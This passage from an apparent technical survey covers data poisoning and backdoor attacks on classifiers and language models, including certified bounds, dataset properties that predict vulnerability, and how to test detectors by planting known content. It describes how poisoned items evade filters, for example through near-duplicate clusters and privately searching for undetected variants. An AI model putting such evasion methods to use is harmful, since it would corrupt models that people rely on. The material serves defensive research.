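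They attribute the difference to the text's many irrelevant features. The IMDB data contain 89,527 distinct words, and most of them have little to do with whether a review is positive. Each irrelevant word gives the attacker more room inside the filter's boundaries without moving the two classes further apart. The digit images have only 784 pixels, and the two digits are easy to separate.

A filter that has to estimate the centres from contaminated data can be much weaker. With 30% planted data, the error rate rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish, because the planted items shifted the centres and so moved the filter's boundaries. Both datasets still resisted attack when at most 5% of the data was planted.

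The calculation requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage. It also assumes that the filter removes no clean data that matter to the model. This limits its use with strict filters, and one of their example settings discards 30% of the data.

### Attacks that five filters missed

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, including the two distance rules above. The other three removed, respectively, items far from their nearest neighbours, items that a preliminary model fitted badly, and items outside the data's main directions of variation. Each filter discarded 5% of each class.

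None of the existing attacks tested could evade these filters, but the paper's three new attacks could. With 3% planted data, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of spam and ordinary emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever filter the defender used.

The planted items were hard to detect partly because they lay close together. A filter that measures the distance to an item's fifth-nearest neighbour will not flag an item with five near-copies. Searching for repetition might expose such a group, but Koh and colleagues note that removing exact duplicates would not be enough, since the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

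The new attacks hardly affected MNIST-1-7 and raised the error rate on Dogfish from 1% to 8%. The limits calculated from clean data in 2017 were therefore right about which datasets would best withstand stronger attacks. However, this test covered only four datasets, and the candidate attacks had already shown that the two text datasets were vulnerable.

A limit on the average error does not protect any particular item. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, give a separate guarantee for each prediction. Their classifier in effect trains on many copies of the data in which each label is flipped with probability q, then takes a vote. If a share p of the vote supports a prediction, an attacker cannot change it by altering up to

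ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

labels. With q = 40%, a vote of 99% guarantees the prediction against 19 altered labels, and a vote of 90% against 6. This guarantee needs no assumptions about the background, but it covers only altered labels and costs some accuracy. On MNIST-1-7, the protected classifier was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary one.

### Separation, spread and the attacker's room

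Simple measurements of the clean data can also indicate which collections are vulnerable. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, train a linear classifier on clean data and compute every item's score, which is the weighted sum of its features. They then measure three quantities:

- Sep, the distance between the average scores of the two classes
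- SD, the standard deviation of the scores within the classes
- Size, the difference between the highest and lowest scores that an item added by the attacker could have

If the classes have average scores of −3 and +3 and a standard deviation of 1, Sep/SD is 6. If the attacker can add items with scores from −10 to 10, Sep/Size is 6/20, or 0.3. If the range is −300 to 300, Sep/Size is only 0.01, and a few planted items can shift the classifier much further. A collection should be hard to poison when both ratios are high. Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack exactly for two classes that follow bell curves in one dimension, and the attack typically does less damage when both ratios are high.

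They then compared the ratios with the damage from the best of several existing attacks, using 3% planted data and no filter. The table gives the results for one kind of linear classifier, a support vector machine:

| Collection | Error rate on clean data | Increase after poisoning (percentage points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
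| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The ratios separate the resistant collections from the vulnerable ones much better than the error rate on clean data does. The classifier made almost no errors on Enron once the researchers had removed the borderline emails, yet poisoning did the most damage there. Its error rate on Enron was more than 20 percentage points lower than on Adult before poisoning and about 9 points higher afterwards.

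Within each group, the ratios are less informative. Adult has the highest ratios, but the attacks did slightly more damage to it than to two of the digit pairs. Its ratios also matched the increase in errors only when Suya and colleagues left out the items that the clean classifier got wrong. The count of seven rows also overstates the evidence, since three are pairs of digits from one collection and two are versions of the same emails.

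A defender cannot use the ratios to predict how large the damage will be. When Suya and colleagues protected Enron with the two distance filters, Sep/Size rose from 0.01 to 0.11, which is higher than the value for Dogfish. Poisoning still raised the error rate by 25.6 percentage points, about three times the increase on Dogfish. A defender who checked only Sep/Size would have been much too optimistic, because Sep/SD had stayed at 1.18.

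Better representations can improve both ratios. Suya and colleagues classified photographs of trucks and ships using representations from several neural networks. With deeper or longer-trained networks, the classes separated more clearly and poisoning did less damage. The correlation between the damage and each ratio was −0.98. They describe their results as correlational, not causal, and their main analysis covers only linear classifiers.

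### Triggers that are easy to learn and easy to see

The shape of the clean data also affects how well a backdoor works. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analyse an attacker who adds a trigger, a fixed shift η, to a share of the training items and gives those items the same label. They count the attack as successful if the poisoned model performs about as well on both clean and triggered inputs as a clean model does on clean inputs.

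When the clean classes follow bell curves, the best trigger of a given length provably points in the direction where the clean data vary least. If the planted share stays fixed, the length needed for success grows only with √(ln n), where n is the number of training items. Increasing the training set from 50,000 to 5 million items raises √(ln n) by 19%. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length along it works. A pixel that is black in every clean image provides such a direction, because even a slight grey there never occurs in clean data.

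Wang and colleagues checked these results in simulations and on images. On CIFAR-10, three attacks with inconspicuous triggers changed the low-variance features more, relative to their normal variation, than an older attack with a visible patch. The theory also explains how a trigger too faint for a person to notice can work so well. It can change brightness only slightly and still be many standard deviations from anything in the clean data.

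An attacker's trigger is easiest to learn in the direction where the background varies least, but a shift of a given length also has its greatest Mahalanobis distance in that direction, which makes the trigger easiest to detect there.

The tension does not guarantee detection, because the defender still has to find the direction in data that may already be contaminated. The theory assumes that the trigger shifts every item in the same way, so it doesn't cover triggers that adapt to each image. It also leaves open what happens when the planted share of the data approaches zero, as it does when an attacker plants a fixed 250 documents in a growing corpus.

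### Harm is not the same as failure to detect

A collection can resist poison even if a filter misses every planted item. On MNIST-1-7, the attacker can add items that the filter accepts, but they do little damage. Conversely, in the original tests of spectral signatures, the four most reliable backdoors were extremely harmful, yet the filter removed every planted image.

A defender also learns little about backdoors from a limit on average error, because backdoors hardly change a model's accuracy on ordinary data. The calculations for linear classifiers therefore cannot replace a test of the detector, but they can help a defender decide where a missed item would matter most, especially if applied to separate parts of the data.

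Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many planted items it took to make a linear classifier misclassify at least half of a chosen group. The number varied considerably between groups in the Adult dataset. In artificial data, nearly every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but when the classes were well separated, the difficulty depended heavily on the group's position.

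The best predictor was the difference in loss on the clean data between the normal model and one that misclassified the group. The attack was much easier when this difference was small. Suppose the normal model has an average loss of 0.30 on the clean data, the second model has 0.31, and each planted item favours the second by 2 units of loss. The attacker must add planted items equal to at least 0.01/2, or 0.5%, of the clean data before training favours the second model. If the second model's loss on the clean data is 0.50 instead, the minimum is 10%.

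Rose and colleagues had less success finding descriptive properties of a group, such as its demographic features, that predicted its vulnerability in general. A defender would therefore have to do the calculation for each group.

### Planting known content

To measure detection directly, a defender can run the following test:

1. Divide the background into parts by source, language, subject or some other property chosen in advance.
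2. Run the detector on clean data from each part and record the false-positive rate.
3. Plant known content in each part in several different amounts.
4. Repeat the full detection procedure, including any training, and record the true-positive and false-positive rates for each part and amount.
5. Check whether the planted content has its intended effect on the model.
6. Test any part that looks weak again with new planted items.

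In an invented example, the detector performs very differently in two parts of a corpus:

| Part of the corpus | Share of the data | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard documents | 80% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 74% | 1% |

The average true-positive rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, assuming the adversary spreads planted items evenly. An adversary who knows where the detector is weak will put every item there, where the true-positive rate is 10%. If 250 items are planted in a corpus of a million, the detector finds about 185 of them when they are spread evenly and 25 when they are all in the weak part. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms in either case. A defender should therefore report the lowest rate for any part along with the average.

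The defender also needs enough planted items in each part. If the defender plants 100 at random across this corpus, only about 20 will land in the weak part. If the detector catches two of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true-positive rate there runs from about 1% to 32%.

A detector that catches every planted item in a test may still miss some in use. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of 100 independent planted items is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when m is about 3%, so 100 catches without a miss give a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the miss rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 catches without a miss. If the defender tests ten parts and wants 95% confidence in all ten limits together, 100 catches without a miss in each part give a higher limit of about 5% per part.

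These figures assume that the planted items are independent trials. Suppose the defender makes 20 copies of each of five triggers, and the detector catches either every copy of a trigger or none. The 100 items then amount to five trials, and if the detector catches all five triggers, the upper limit is 45%. Variety among the planted items can therefore matter more than their number.

The choice of parts can also mislead. Bi and colleagues warn that analysts who use the same data to find groups and to test them overstate the evidence, and that small groups are easy to discover by chance. If a detector catches 74% of planted items everywhere and a defender plants 20 items in each of 20 parts, the worst part's measured rate will be about 56% by chance alone. A new round of planting in that part would show whether the weakness is real.

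Step 2 is useful even before the defender plants anything. *TraceGuard*'s tests on clean corpora had already shown that it removed far more of one source than of the others. A wide spread of scores on clean data is another warning sign. In *Checkerboard* (2026), a detector missed most of 20 planted images because clean images scored anywhere from 0.4 to 0.95, where 1 means anomalous.

### Published planting tests

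Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, planted the same trigger, a small white square, in a set of chest X-rays and in CIFAR-10. The planted images made up 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and every test was run five times with different random seeds. The table shows the average results:

| Background and planted share | Backdoor success | True-positive rate, activation clustering | AUROC, spectral signatures |
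|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays, 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.55 |

With 10% planted in CIFAR-10, activation clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked almost every time. A defender who had tested only the two smaller amounts would have concluded that the filter worked well.

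Tamang suggests that a rule in the filter caused this failure, and the variety of the photographs probably did not. To avoid flagging natural subgroups, the filter ignores the smaller cluster in a class if it contains more than 35% of the images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the planted images all receive the same label. At a planted share of 5%, 2,500 planted images make up a third of their class, just under the cut-off. At 10%, 5,000 planted images make up half of the class, which is above the cut-off.

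Similar arithmetic may explain the spectral result. When half the images in a class are planted, the class average lies midway between the clean and planted images, so both groups are about equally far from it and get similar scores.

At the two smaller amounts, both filters did better on the X-rays than on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with a homogeneous background helping the defender, but the collections also differ in size and number of classes, so the same planted share of the whole collection is a different share of the target class. To isolate the effect of variety, an experimenter would have to use collections with the same size and number of classes.

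In the clean runs, activation clustering flagged no X-rays, but it flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the CIFAR-10 images in two of the five runs and none in the other three. A defender who ran the CIFAR-10 test only once could easily have reported a false-positive rate of zero.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) illustrates why a defender should check whether the planted content works. Its detector tried 21 prefixes on language models fine-tuned with varying numbers of poisoned examples and recorded how often each prefix triggered the attack. The most effective prefix triggered it 2% of the time with no poisoned examples, 2% with 5, 28% with 15 and 53% with 20.

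The five poisoned examples had not created a working backdoor, so the detector was right to treat that model as clean. A training-data filter that missed the same five examples would still have failed at its task. The 21 prefixes also included the real trigger, which a defender would not normally know, as a reference point.

### What an oracle detector's failure shows

A planting test can include an oracle detector, which is given information the ordinary detector lacks, such as the planted content's target or a perfect reference sample. If the oracle succeeds where the ordinary detector fails, the missing information caused the failure. Better information of that kind will not help if the oracle fails too.

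The failure of *Phantom Transfer*'s oracle filters shows a limit of word counts and of that language-model judge, not of all possible detectors. For example, a filter that only counts words will give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score, even with a perfect reference sample, but a filter that considers word order can tell them apart.

Proving a limit on every detector that uses the same information requires comparing P and Q themselves, for example by their total variation distance.

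An oracle's success can be just as misleading, as the MNIST-1-7 results showed once the filter had to estimate the class centres itself. A test should therefore include the detector the defender will use, fitted to data that contain the planted items.

### Attacks that nobody planted

A planting test measures detection only for the kinds of content in the test. The 3% limit from 100 catches applies to the average over the process that produced those 100 items, and an adversary does not have to use that process. Suppose 2% of the possible variants of an attack evade the detector. A defender who plants 100 random variants has a 13% chance of seeing no misses. An adversary who can run the detector privately will find a variant that evades it after about 50 attempts on average, and can then use it every time.

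The five filters that Koh and colleagues tested are an example of this problem. A planting test with the existing attacks would have made the filters look safe on Enron, where the new attacks succeeded. Steinhardt and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that success against known attacks cannot rule out failure against a new one. Adding more kinds of attack to the test helps, but the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no finite list can establish that a detector works against every attack.

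The calculated limits cover even attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as their assumptions hold. Steinhardt and colleagues' limit applies to every set of items the filter allows, but only for models with a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. For other models, a defender can ask someone who knows exactly how the detector works to try to defeat it, then add whatever gets through to the next planting test.
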